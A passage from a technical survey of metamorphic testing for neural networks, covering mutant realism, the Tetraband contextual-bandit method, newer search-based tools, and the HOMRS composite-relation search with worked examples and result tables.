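All these faults come from scientific programs. The paper sorts its deliberate faults into five kinds, such as breaking the conservation of energy or making a numerical method converge too slowly. The kinds come from a companion paper, *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026), which used 292 mutants of 12 programs. One of those programs is a neural network that imitates a simulation, but neither paper tests an image classifier. The theorem holds for any kill table, so it applies to classifiers too. How often representatives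 are safe for classifiers is still unknown, and the ResNet table is too small to show it.

### How realistic the mutants are

A complete subset is complete only for the mutants in the table. Whether it also catches real faults depends on how closely the mutants resemble them. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) measured this resemblance in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, using 86 real faults from four public collections, 19 in the training data and 67 in the training program. Each fault came with a corrected version, and they made mutants from it in two ways.

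- **Pre-training mutants** have a fault in the data or the training program, so each one requires training a new network. A tool called DeepCrime made them using 24 kinds of change based on reported faults, such as wrong labels or a lower learning rate.
- **Post-training mutants** have a fault in the finished network, such as noise in the weights or two swapped neurons. Earlier studies found that they take 60 to 150 times less computing. A tool called DeepMutation++ made these.

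Ahmed and colleagues trained each version five times. For every test input, they calculated the share of the five runs in which the correct network classified the input correctly and the faulty one did not. Suppose one mutant and one real fault give the following results on three images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Real fault | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
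| Smaller of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Larger of the two | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The coupling strength is the total of the smaller values divided by the mutant's total, 1.0/1.4 or 0.71. It measures how much the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. The overlap is the same total divided by the total of the larger values, 1.0/2.2 or 0.45. It is lower because it also counts image 3, which exposes the real fault but not the mutant.

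Pre-training mutants were more realistic. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in these mutants' favour. A statistical test on the medians, which doesn't depend on how ties are counted, also clearly favoured them. But these mutants only partly resembled the real faults. For most kinds of pre-training change, the median coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Both measures were lower for faults in the training data, which the tools imitated poorly.

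These figures concern labelled test images, so they don't show directly whether a mutant and a real fault violate the same relations. Under Li and colleagues' condition, if the mutants are treated as representatives of the real faults, a complete subset is sure to catch a real fault only if, for at least one mutant, every relation that kills it also detects that fault. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this, and a low overlap on images gives little reason to assume it.

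The few hard-to-kill mutants matter most because they determine which relations the tester must keep. Mutants that many relations kill, such as c49, usually don't affect the choice. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, found that being hard to kill and being realistic are separate qualities, and that a mutant can easily have one without the other. They too used test images, but if the finding also holds for relations, the mutants that force a tester to keep a relation are no more likely than others to resemble a real mistake.

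To choose better mutants, they also used three of the four collections to identify the kinds of change that most often produced mutants that were both realistic and hard to kill. Applying only those changes to the fourth collection cut the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194, a 55.6% reduction. The share of mutants with both qualities rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, but the typical mutant was about as realistic as before. The method therefore reduces the work of building a kill table without making the table much more trustworthy.

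Some entries in the table may also be due to chance. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which applying the same post-training change twice produced mutants with different accuracy. The difference was 44 percentage points in one example and 63 in the other. A relation could kill one of the two mutants and not the other, so a tester should generate each mutant several times before dropping a relation that seems redundant.

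The ResNet mutants are the more realistic kind, made before training, but Dwarakanath and colleagues did not change settings such as the learning rate. Of the 86 real faults, 34 involved such settings, more than any other category, and the three relations may be poorly suited to finding these faults. Turning the images or reordering their colours would probably expose a badly chosen learning rate only if it made training erratic. The scaling relation would hold at any learning rate, so it would not expose a bad one.

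## Learning which relation to try on which input: adaptive metamorphic testing

A complete subset applies the same relations to every input, but a relation that exposes a weakness on one picture may hold on the next. Spieker and Gotlieb measured this in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019; journal version 2020), using a network that sorts the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. They applied seven changes, none of which should affect the answer, to all 10,000 test photographs. The table gives the percentage of changed photographs that the network misclassified, for five of the categories and for all ten.

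| Change | Aeroplane | Dog | Frog | Horse | Truck | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | 14.9 | 53.9 | 29.3 | 92.4 | 43.3 | 51.1 |
| Rotation by 30° | 25.5 | 46.1 | 20.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Inverted colours | 16.5 | 70.3 | 41.8 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| Slant by 30° | 11.2 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 | 30.7 |
| Greyscale | 4.7 | 26.0 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Blur | 10.6 | 13.5 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
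| Mirror | 2.9 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Turning the picture upside down is the most effective change overall, but inverting the colours exposes more errors on dogs, and slanting the picture exposes more on trucks. Adaptive metamorphic testing tries one change on each picture and uses the verdict to choose better changes for later pictures, without needing a kill table.

### Relations as the arms of a bandit

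The method treats the choice of relation as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and a coin spent learning about one machine can't be spent on another. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before each play that may help predict which machine will pay.

Here each arm is a relation, and the context is a list of numbers that describes the source input. The reward is 1 if the test violates the relation and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing a relation based on the context.

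Spieker and Gotlieb obtained the context by running each picture through a second, ready-made network (ResNet-18) with its final layer removed, so that it outputs 512 numbers. They also tried a short fingerprint of the picture's appearance, but it was not informative enough. The policy is a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

Rotating and slanting also need an angle, which a separate bandit chooses after the main bandit has chosen the relation. There are 36 rotations, in steps of 5 degrees from −90 to 90, and 18 slants from −45 to 45. With the five changes that have no setting, this makes 59 possible changes.

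### The algorithm, line by line

The tester supplies a set of relations, the program, a collection of source inputs and the number of tests to run. The numbers below match the lines of the published algorithm.

1. Set the test counter to 0.
2. Load the bandit from an earlier round of testing, or create a new one.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 9 until the counter reaches the chosen number of tests.
4. Draw a source input.
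5. Calculate its context.
6. Let the bandit select a relation and, if necessary, an angle.
7. Create the follow-up input, run the program on it and obtain a verdict.
8. Update the policy with the context, the relation and the verdict.
9. Add 1 to the counter.
10. End the loop.
11. Return the trained bandit for the next round of testing.

Line 8 is harder than it looks, because the test gives a verdict only for the relation that the bandit tried. Nobody knows whether the other six would have produced a violation on the same picture. Tetraband, the tool that implements the method, handles this with the doubly robust estimate, which Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, explain in terms of losses. For rewards, the estimate for the relation *a* that the bandit tried is

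r̂(a) = q(a) + (r − q(a)) / p(a),

where r is the observed reward, q(a) the reward that the bandit had predicted, and p(a) the probability with which it chose that relation. For every other relation, the estimate is just the prediction q.

Suppose the predicted reward for rotation is 0.6, the bandit chooses rotation with probability 0.05, and rotation would reveal a violation, which gives a reward of 1. The estimate is then 0.6 + 0.4/0.05 = 8.6 if the bandit tries rotation and 0.6 if it doesn't. The average is 0.05 × 8.6 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 1, which is the true reward. Estimates for relations that the bandit seldom tries are therefore correct on average, although single estimates can be far off.

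Line 6 has to balance exploitation, which means using the relation that currently looks best, against exploration, which means trying others. The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With K relations and an exploration rate ε, the probability of choosing relation *a* is

p(a) = ε/K + (1 − ε) if *a* is the policy's choice, and ε/K otherwise.

Tetraband uses ε = 0.1. With seven relations, the favourite gets a probability of 91.4% and each of the others 1.4%.

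Tetraband combines this with online cover, a method that Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014) developed in *Taming the Monster*. According to VW's *Contextual Bandit algorithms*, a guide to the software library that Tetraband uses, online cover trains several policies and deliberately makes their choices differ. It then chooses among all the actions it has not yet learned are bad in the given context. Tetraband trains three policies.

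Bietti and colleagues compared exploration methods on more than 500 datasets. A policy that never explored on purpose came a close second overall, ahead of a variant of online cover, because the variety of contexts already made it try different actions. But such a policy can fail badly on problems that need deliberate exploration. Testers have a further reason to explore because the program changes between rounds, so a relation that never exposed a fault in the last version may expose one in the next.

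### A short run with three relations

In this made-up run, the context is whether the picture shows a horse or a bird. For each kind of picture, the bandit estimates a relation's reward as (violations + 1) / (tries + 2), so every estimate starts at 0.50. The estimates are listed in the order upside down, greyscale, blur.

| Test | Picture | Estimates before | Relation tried | Verdict | Its new estimate |
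|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horse | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Greyscale (tie) | holds | 0.33 |
| 2 | Bird | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Greyscale (tie) | violated | 0.67 |
| 3 | Horse | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 | Upside down (tie) | violated | 0.67 |
| 4 | Bird | 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 | Greyscale (best) | holds | 0.50 |
| 5 | Horse | 0.67, 0.33, 0.50 | Upside down (best) | violated | 0.75 |
| 6 | Bird | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Upside down (tie) | violated | 0.67 |
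| 7 | Horse | 0.75, 0.33, 0.50 | Blur (exploration) | holds | 0.33 |

Greyscale looked like the best relation for birds after test 2 partly by luck. In the real data, it caused errors on 28% of birds, while turning them upside down caused errors on 38%. Without exploration, the bandit might never have tried blur on a horse, because turning the image upside down already had a higher estimate.

### Tetraband against random choice

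Spieker and Gotlieb tested two freely available networks. The classifier was SqueezeNet, pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. They counted any change in the predicted category between the original and the altered picture as a violation, so the test needed no labels.

The object detector, an SSD network trained on the COCO photographs, draws a box around each object and names it. For changes such as rotation, the correct boxes must move with the picture. The score was mean average precision, which is higher when the names are correct and the boxes overlap well with those drawn by people. Spieker and Gotlieb counted a violation when the score for a picture fell by more than 0.05, so this test did need labels.

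Each run went through the test pictures once, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| | Classifier | Object detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per run | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Score on unaltered pictures | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Score after randomly chosen changes | 72.9% | 36.3% |
| Score after Tetraband's changes | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| Time per test, random choice | 0.06 s | 0.56 s |
| Time per test, Tetraband | 0.10 s | 0.63 s |

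Tetraband clearly exposed more errors per test than choosing changes at random. It was also much faster than trying all 59 changes on every picture. For the classifier, trying them all would take 590,000 tests, or about ten hours at 0.06 seconds each, compared with about 17 minutes for one Tetraband run.

Tetraband's advantage over random choice depends on how slow the tested network is. In the time Tetraband needs to run 10,000 tests on the classifier, random choice can run about 16,700. Tetraband's tests find about 4,600 errors, and the random tests find about 4,500. For the object detector, learning adds only 0.07 seconds to a test that takes 0.56 seconds, so the advantage remains.

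A simpler strategy would also have beaten Tetraband on the classifier. Turning every picture upside down leaves about 49% correctly classified, below Tetraband's 54.0%. The tester wouldn't know in advance that this change works best, but could try each of the seven changes on 100 pictures, then apply whichever caused the most errors to the rest. If the trial picked correctly, about 49% of all the altered pictures, including those in the trial, would be misclassified, compared with 46% for Tetraband. Spieker and Gotlieb compared Tetraband only with random choice and exhaustive testing.

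In the same data, a tester who always used the best change for the picture's true category would cause errors on 57.5% of pictures, only 6.4 points more than by turning every picture upside down. A tester might gain more by also using differences between pictures of the same category. Tetraband did learn to match relations to pictures to some extent, because six of the seven relations produced violations more often on the pictures for which it selected them than on the whole set. The exception was rotation, which Spieker and Gotlieb attribute to the many ineffective angles that the bandit had to try first. On the object detector, with half as many tests, no relation produced violations more often on the pictures selected for it than on the whole set.

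Anyone repeating the experiment may have to update the code first, because HelgeS warns on the tool's public code page, *Tetraband*, that it might not work with Python 3.

### The smallest turn that changes the answer

Knowing that a network fails on images rotated by 90 degrees is of little use if the camera never tilts that far. Spieker and Gotlieb therefore also used the bandit to look for the robustness boundary, the smallest setting of a relation that is likely to produce a violation.

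They changed the reward to steer the bandit towards small angles. A violation at 5 degrees in either direction gives a reward of 10,000, which halves with each further 5 degrees. The bandit for angles uses this reward in both experiments, while the main bandit always gets a reward of 1 for a violation.

The halving strongly favors smaller turns. Suppose a 5-degree turn changes the answer for 2% of a certain kind of picture, giving an average reward of 200. The table shows how often a larger turn must change the answer to give the same average reward.

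| Turn | Reward for a violation | Violation rate needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10,000 | 2% |
| 10° | 5,000 | 4% |
| 20° | 1,250 | 16% |
| 30° | 312.5 | 64% |
| 45° | 39 | impossible |

A bandit that maximised this reward would keep choosing a 5-degree turn that exposes nothing 98% of the time. This may be another reason why rotation did worse than expected in the main experiment. The angle the bandit chooses most often also isn't the boundary, so the tester has to find the boundary from the violation rate for each angle. For angles the bandit rarely chooses, those rates come from exploration.

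When the bandit was limited to rotation, the rates it recorded closely followed those from exhaustive testing. For the classifier, more than 10% of pictures changed category when turned by 10 degrees or more, a tilt that a badly mounted camera could easily produce. The object detector was much more sensitive to small turns. The two networks can't be compared directly, though, because the detector's score was lower even without rotation and mean average precision changes with small shifts of a box.

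These are averages over many pictures. To find the smallest rotation that makes the network fail on one picture, the tester could try 5 degrees, then 10, and so on in both directions, which takes up to 36 runs. A binary search would be quicker but unreliable, because a network may fail at 10 degrees and pass at 15.

### What the reward encourages

A learner that earns a reward for every violation earns it even when the altered picture no longer shows anything. Suppose a tester added an eighth relation that paints the whole picture black. The network would give every black picture the same category, and since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, about 90% of pictures would change category and earn the reward. Of the seven original changes, only turning horses upside down produces violations more often. The bandit would soon paint nearly every picture black, and none of those violations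 would reveal a fault.

Adaptive metamorphic testing doesn't check whether an altered picture is still valid, so the main bandit gets the same reward for an upside-down truck as for a slightly blurred one. The main protection is that a person chooses the relations and the range of angles before the bandit starts. The halving reward adds some protection for rotating and slanting, but it depends only on the angle, not on whether a person could still recognise the object, and it doesn't apply to the five changes without a setting.

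The experiment shows the effect in a milder form. A person can recognise an upside-down horse, so the relation is arguably valid. But the network had probably seen few or none in training, and a user may never submit one. Spieker and Gotlieb acknowledge that such pictures may fall outside the range the network is trained for. They give this as a reason not to train on them, but still count the violations as weaknesses.

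The reward is also the same for the thousandth failure on an upside-down horse as for the first. A tester learns little from the later failures, and when the number of tests is fixed, repeating them leaves fewer tests for other relations that might expose a different weakness. Exploration limits this repetition but doesn't remove it.

One fix is to multiply the reward by the probability that the violation is genuine. A relation that produces violations on 50% of pictures, 30% of them genuine, then has an average reward of 0.15 per test. A relation that produces violations on 20% of pictures, 90% of them genuine, averages 0.18 and ranks higher. The tester has to estimate this probability, either by inspecting samples or with an automatic check like the one HOMRS uses.

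### Feedback in ordinary programs

For ordinary programs, Sun and others developed feedback-directed metamorphic testing, which also uses earlier verdicts to choose the next test. *AIM* (2024), a study of security testing, summarises the method's two parts. Adaptive partition testing sorts the source inputs into categories and favours the categories that have exposed faults. A separate strategy picks the relation whose follow-up input differs most from earlier follow-up inputs.

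Unlike feedback-directed testing, which learns which source inputs to choose, Tetraband draws source inputs without regard to earlier verdicts and learns which relation to apply to each. In the parking example, feedback-directed testing might learn to concentrate on overnight stays, while a bandit would learn which relation to use on them.

On four laboratory programs, one GNU program and one industrial program, feedback-directed testing needed fewer tests and less time than ordinary metamorphic testing to detect the same number of faults. Rewarding violations is safer for these programs, because only a faulty program can violate a relation deduced from its specification. For an image classifier, feedback-directed testing's rule for choosing relations would have the same drawback as the 2004 guideline, since the most different picture may also be the least recognisable.

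Most tests pass, and a pass gives little information, so testers of ordinary software can also use a better signal than the verdict alone. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) measures the code that one run in a pair executes and the other doesn't. A tool that tests database systems found 41% more bugs when guided by this measure than when guided by ordinary code coverage. The measure would give almost no information about a network that runs the same code for every picture.

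### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent tools for neural networks have mostly kept the idea of feedback but replaced the bandit. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* presents MetaVLM, which searches separately for each picture. It uses NSGA-II, an algorithm that evolves a population of candidate changes and keeps those that offer the best trade-offs between two aims. One aim is to change the model's answer as much as possible. The other is to change the picture as little as possible, measured by

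Σ |θ − θ₀| / θₘₐₓ,

where θ is the setting of a change, θ₀ the setting that leaves the picture alone, and θₘₐₓ the largest deviation allowed. For example, the tool may turn a picture by at most 5 degrees and shift it by at most 3%. A turn of 3 degrees and a shift of 2% add up to 3/5 + 2/3, or about 1.27.

The researchers compared the search with random choice on 30 underwater photographs, running each method ten times and scoring both aims together. For the model CLIP, the search was significantly better on 16 photographs and worse on one. For BLIP, it was better on 11 and worse on seven. When the tools applied a single change, 92.8% of the search's attempts on BLIP produced a violation, compared with 37.8% of the random attempts.

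The narrow ranges protect against ruined pictures better than Tetraband's range of up to 90 degrees, but they can still change the correct answer. Scaling, with a zoom between 0.7 and 1.3, produced the most violations in BLIP. If the picture keeps its size, a zoom of 1.3 shows only 59% of the original area. A fish near the edge then disappears, and the correct count drops by one. The paper doesn't report how many violations had such a cause.

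Unlike the bandit, the search starts from scratch on each picture, so it needs many runs of the model for every new one. *Boosting the Cost-Effectiveness of Metamorphic Test Case Pair Selection for DNN Testing* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to limiting computation, using a surrogate model that stands in for the network under test to help select pairs of source and follow-up inputs.

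*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward. The tester chooses some changes and divides each into severity levels, and the tool estimates the network's accuracy at every combination of levels. With three changes at six levels each (including "none"), the tool runs the 90 combinations that involve one or two changes and predicts the accuracy for the 125 that involve all three.

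If the changes acted independently, a network's accuracy after several changes would be the product of its accuracies after each change alone. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% after all three. Changes often interact, so the tool trains a random forest, a standard prediction method, on the results for one and two changes. On five image and language tasks, its overall estimate of accuracy under three or four changes was off by less than 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network.

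The tool covers both mild and severe changes, so it does not favour changes that ruin the pictures, and the tester can see how severe a change must be before accuracy becomes unacceptable. However, it needs labelled inputs, and it predicts how often the network will fail under a combination but not on which pictures.

Rewarding violations is easier to justify for networks that read program code, because renaming a variable consistently cannot change what the program does. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of such networks. Many applied a fixed list of changes without feedback. Others used the network's confidence to guide the search, which gives more information than Tetraband's reward of 0 or 1. Tetraband gives no reward for a change that lowers the score but leaves the category the same, while a search guided by confidence can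 add a second change to it. Asgari and colleagues recommend adaptive methods that chain changes in this way, since a chain may expose weaknesses that no single change does.

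## Searching for small sets of combined relations: HOMRS

A network that handles a slight rotation and a slight blur separately may still fail when a tester applies both to the same picture. There are far too many possible combinations to try them all. HOMRS, a tool that Tambon and colleagues presented in 2021, searches for at most five combinations that together expose many failures. The two versions of their paper use different methods to check that the altered pictures are still valid.

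### What a chain of relations gains and loses

A composite relation applies several simpler relations in sequence. The follow-up input of each relation becomes the source input of the next, and the tester compares only the first and last outputs. For example, with x in degrees, sin(180 − x) = sin x and sin(x + 180) = −sin x combine into sin(360 − x) = −sin x.

The order in which relations are combined usually matters, as Towey and colleagues point out. Suppose a dot lies 10 pixels to the right of a picture's centre. A quarter turn anticlockwise followed by a shift of 2 pixels to the right puts it 10 pixels above the centre and 2 to the right. Shifting first and then turning puts it 12 pixels directly above the centre. Some relations can be combined in only one order, and others can't be combined at all.

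Checking ten relations separately takes eleven runs per source input, while checking a chain of all ten takes two, and a longer chain would still take two. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024) notes that chain length doesn't affect the number of runs for software that controls physical machines, although it uses chains to get more varied tests.

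The saving can come at a price. Suppose a faulty sine program returns sin 2x. For x = 50 it gives 0.985.

| Relation | Follow-up input | Output required | Output returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(180 − x) = sin x | 130 | 0.985 | −0.985 | violated |
| sin(x + 180) = −sin x | 230 | −0.985 | 0.985 | violated |
| Both in sequence | 310 | −0.985 | −0.985 | holds |

The program breaks both relations, but the two errors cancel. This can also happen with a classifier if rotating an image changes the predicted label from "mug" to "bowl" and blurring changes it back.

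Early studies were nevertheless favourable. According to Towey and colleagues, a 2008 experiment found that a composite relation seemed to detect the faults that its components detected between them, and a 2012 experiment found that composites were normally more cost-effective. Qiu and others later worked out conditions under which combining relations should not reduce fault detection. These concern whether the input transformations and output relations are one-to-one, meaning that they never turn two different values into the same one.

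Composing two metamorphic relations can hide a fault that one of them exposes. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two input transformations, and o₁ and o₂ the changes they should cause in the output. Suppose the program f always satisfies the second relation but violates the first on input x, so that f(r₁(x)) ≠ o₁(f(x)). When r₁ and then r₂ are applied to x, the program outputs o₂(f(r₁(x))), but the composite relation requires o₂(o₁(f(x))). If o₂ is one-to-one, these two values differ, so the composite exposes the fault. If o₂ squares its input, a wrong value of −3 and a right value of 3 both become 9, and the composite misses the fault.

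The argument covers programs that violate only one of the two relations. Both sine relations are one-to-one, yet sin 2x escapes detection, so one-to-one relations don't always prevent cancellation.

There is less evidence on composite relations for neural networks, and it is less favourable. In *On the Cost-Effectiveness of Composite Metamorphic Relations for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Arrieta (2022) tested an image classifier and found that composite relations revealed fewer failures than their components, though the results were preliminary. This doesn't contradict the 2012 study, since a composite relation can reveal fewer failures in total but more per run.

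### How HOMRS builds its sets

For pictures of handwritten digits, the first version of HOMRS starts from six elementary changes: rotating by up to 10 degrees, shifting by up to 2 pixels, slanting, shrinking by up to 5%, blurring and raising the contrast. Tambon and colleagues set the ranges by trial and error so that the digits stayed recognisable. HOMRS combines up to three changes into a chain, and up to five chains into a set.

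Six changes give 258 possible sequences of one to three steps, if a step may repeat. There are more than nine billion ways to pick five of these sequences, not counting the choice of angles. HOMRS therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which evolves sets of sequences much as GenMorph evolves single relations.

HOMRS stores each set as a tree, where each path from the root to a leaf is one chain. Crossover swaps whole chains between two sets. Mutation gives a change a new setting (70% of the time), switches it off (20%) or replaces it with a random one (10%).

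### Three scores for a set of relations

**Kill ratio** is the share of source images on which at least one chain in the set changes the network's answer:

KR = (1/|T|) · Σ B(t),

where T is the set of images and B(t) is 1 if some chain changes the answer for image t and 0 otherwise. Suppose one chain changes the answer on the first and second of four images, and another on the second and third. The kill ratio is 3/4. A third chain that changes the answer only on the second image adds nothing, so the score favours chains that complement one another. It needs no labels.

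**Neuron coverage** is the share of the network's neurons that at least one test image activates:

NCov = N_act / N_tot.

A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold, often 0. The measure is modeled on statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute.

**Similarity** compares the neurons that different versions of an image activate. For an original image and its K altered copies, HOMRS records which neurons are on and which are off, and compares every pair of versions. The published formula is

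Nsim = (1 / (N_tot · P)) · Σ H(a(tᵢ), a(tⱼ)),

where P is the number of pairs, a(t) is the on-off pattern for version t, and H is the Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose state differs. HOMRS averages this over all images and tries to make it small.

The formula as printed is a distance, so minimising it would favour chains that all have the same effect. Suppose a network has five neurons, and the three pairs of versions differ in one, two and three of them. The printed formula gives 6/15 = 0.4, while the share of neurons in the same state is 9/15 = 0.6. Tambon and colleagues report values between 0.73 and 0.94 and treat lower ones as better. A mild change to a picture is unlikely to flip three quarters of the neurons, so the code probably counts matching neurons.

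This score also discourages large sets, because an extra chain that barely affects the network raises the average similarity. But the firm limit on size is the budget of five chains.

### Pareto fronts and NSGA-II

The three scores can conflict. Suppose a search has produced four sets with these made-up values, leaving coverage aside.

| Set | Kill ratio (higher is better) | Similarity (lower is better) |
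|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.92 |
| B | 80% | 0.85 |
| C | 70% | 0.80 |
| D | 65% | 0.83 |

Set C beats D on both scores, so D can be dropped. None of A, B and C beats another on both. These three form the Pareto front, the candidates for which no other is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Adding the scores together would produce a winner, but the tester would first have to decide how many percentage points of kill ratio a 0.01 reduction in similarity is worth.

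NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm in both HOMRS and MetaVLM, improves the whole front at once.

1. It scores every set in the population. The first version of HOMRS used 50 sets.
2. It puts the Pareto front in the first rank, removes it, puts the front of the remaining sets in the second rank, and so on.
3. It fills the next population from the best ranks downwards. If only part of a rank fits, it prefers sets whose scores lie far from their neighbours', which keeps the trade-offs varied.
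4. It creates new sets by crossover and mutation, and lets the best old sets compete with them, so that a good set doesn't get lost.

Running thousands of candidate sets on every test image would take too long, so HOMRS searches on small samples. The first version used five samples of 100 images. The front from each sample became part of the starting population for the next, on the assumption that a set that works on one sample will probably work on another.

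That version then took one set from each of the five fronts, choosing the five most similar sets, and averaged their settings. For example, rotations of 4 and 6 degrees became a rotation of 5 degrees. Averaging is risky if the matched settings are far apart, since rotations of 8 and −8 degrees average to no rotation.

### Monte Carlo dropout as a validity check

All three scores can be high for a chain that ruins the pictures, as Tetraband's reward can. To guard against this, *DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019), an earlier search tool from the same university, allowed only one geometric change per picture, because several at once often produce meaningless images. It also rejected pictures whose structure differed too much from the original's. HOMRS allows several geometric changes in one chain, so it needs another safeguard.

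In the first version of the paper, five raters each labelled 750 digits, half of them original and half altered by the chains. They misread 37 of the 1,875 altered digits (2.0%) and 29 of the 1,875 originals (1.5%). Even if every misreading fell on a different image, raters would misread about 10% of the images after five chains. The network's answer changed on 95% of the images, so at least 85% were probably real failures.

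The final version uses the network's own uncertainty instead of raters. Dropout randomly switches off some neurons at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the tester leaves it on and runs the network on the same picture many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and disagreement between the runs indicates uncertainty. One simple measure is the share of runs whose answer differs from the most common one.

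| Picture | Answers in ten runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | ten times 7 | 0% |
| Smudged 7 | eight times 7, twice 1 | 20% |
| Picture of a shoe | four times 7, three times 2, three times 5 | 60% |

HOMRS draws an uncertainty profile, a curve that describes how certain the network is over a whole collection of images. A higher curve means a more certain network. Tambon and colleagues compared the profiles of adversarial examples and out-of-distribution images. Adversarial examples are ordinary images with a change that a person hardly notices but that alters the network's answer. Out-of-distribution images, like the shoe, are unlike the images the network was trained on. Tambon and colleagues set a limit between the two curves, and the profile of each chain must stay above it.

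The limit is a constraint and not a fourth score. HOMRS therefore can't accept a chain that breaks it in exchange for more failures.

A sample of easy images can make a damaging chain look acceptable, because the network remains fairly certain about such images even after the change. HOMRS therefore adds images about which the network is most uncertain when it restarts the search on a new sample. A chain that stays above the limit on these images is more likely to stay above it on the rest. Tambon and colleagues varied the share of uncertain images and found that a smaller share gave better scores but lower profiles, sometimes below the limit, so they chose a high share. One summary in the paper states the opposite effect, but the detailed discussion and the conclusion both support the finding given here.

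### Results on digits and house numbers

Tambon and colleagues tested the final version on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and on VGG, a larger one that classifies digits from photographs of house numbers in SVHN. The table gives the results on the full test sets, which contain 10,000 images for MNIST and about 26,000 for SVHN.

| | Digits: HOMRS | Digits: random sets | House numbers: HOMRS | House numbers: random sets |
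|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one failure | 7,825 | 2,175 | 10,738 | 4,665 |
| All failures | 15,926 | 3,021 | 20,355 | 7,863 |
| Neuron coverage | 83.0% | 81.7% | 78.5% | 77.8% |

The search clearly chose better chains than random selection did. Kill ratios were also similar on the test images and on the small set of calibration images that HOMRS had searched with. For digits, they were 78.3% on the test images and 76.4% on the calibration images, and for house numbers they were 41.3% and 43.5%. The chosen chains therefore worked on new images of the same kind.

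Random sets are a weak baseline, though. The first version of the paper says that its chains outperform elementary changes, but its experiments compare the chains with random sets and DeepEvolution, not with the six changes applied one at a time. Its results are therefore compatible with Arrieta's finding that chains reveal fewer failures than their components. Applying the six changes separately would take six follow-up runs per image, only one more than the five chains take.

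Tambon and colleagues also compared HOMRS with three tools that generate a separate alteration for each picture. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of the picture, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Both look for failures and high neuron coverage at the same time. The third tool, a distribution-aware generator, adds a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. All the tools started from the same 500 images.

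| | Digits: failures | Digits: coverage | House numbers: failures | House numbers: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMRS, all failures | 825 | 79.9% | 391 | 68.4% |
| HOMRS, images with a failure | 399 | 79.9% | 210 | 68.4% |
| DeepXplore | 129 | 75.4% | 291 | 61.6% |
| DLFuzz | 134 | 76.1% | 1,272 | 67.1% |
| Distribution-aware generator | 94 | 74.6% | 169 | 60.3% |

HOMRS easily outperformed the other methods on the digits. On the house numbers, DLFuzz found more than three times as many failures as HOMRS, and HOMRS beat DeepXplore only if each image could be counted several times. Tambon and colleagues suggest that VGG resists small shifts and rotations better than LeNet, and that the permitted ranges were too narrow to cause many failures in VGG.

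HOMRS took about 18,000 seconds (5 hours) on the house-number images, and DLFuzz took about 60,000 (nearly 17 hours). In those runs DLFuzz produced about 1,100 failures, or one every 55 seconds, compared with one every 46 seconds for HOMRS. HOMRS has a larger advantage with more images, because DLFuzz has to start again on each one, while a tester can apply the finished HOMRS chains to all 26,000 test images with no further search.

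Finished chains are also fast enough to check a network while it is in use. In the first version, Tambon and colleagues retrained the digit network on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, which cut the kill ratio from 95% to 9.7%. They then treated any image whose answer changed under a chain as suspicious. This flagged 92% of 4,000 pictures from collections of clothing, photographs and letters, but also nearly one in ten ordinary digits. Each test took 0.8 milliseconds on average.

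### Is a network's uncertainty a fair judge of validity?

Without the uncertainty check, HOMRS could have chosen much worse chains. On the digits, the random sets with the highest kill ratios each contained a chain whose profile resembled that of out-of-distribution images, and the check rejected these sets.

DeepXplore and the distribution-aware generator failed the same test, falling below the limit on both networks, and DLFuzz partly failed it on the digits. These results depend on HOMRS's own criterion, however. The distribution-aware generator filters images with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. When Tambon and colleagues applied this filter to their adversarial examples, it rejected more than 90% of them, about the same share as for the out-of-distribution images. They conclude that uncertainty is the better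 criterion, since adversarial examples still look like digits. They also acknowledge that the choice of limit needs more justification.

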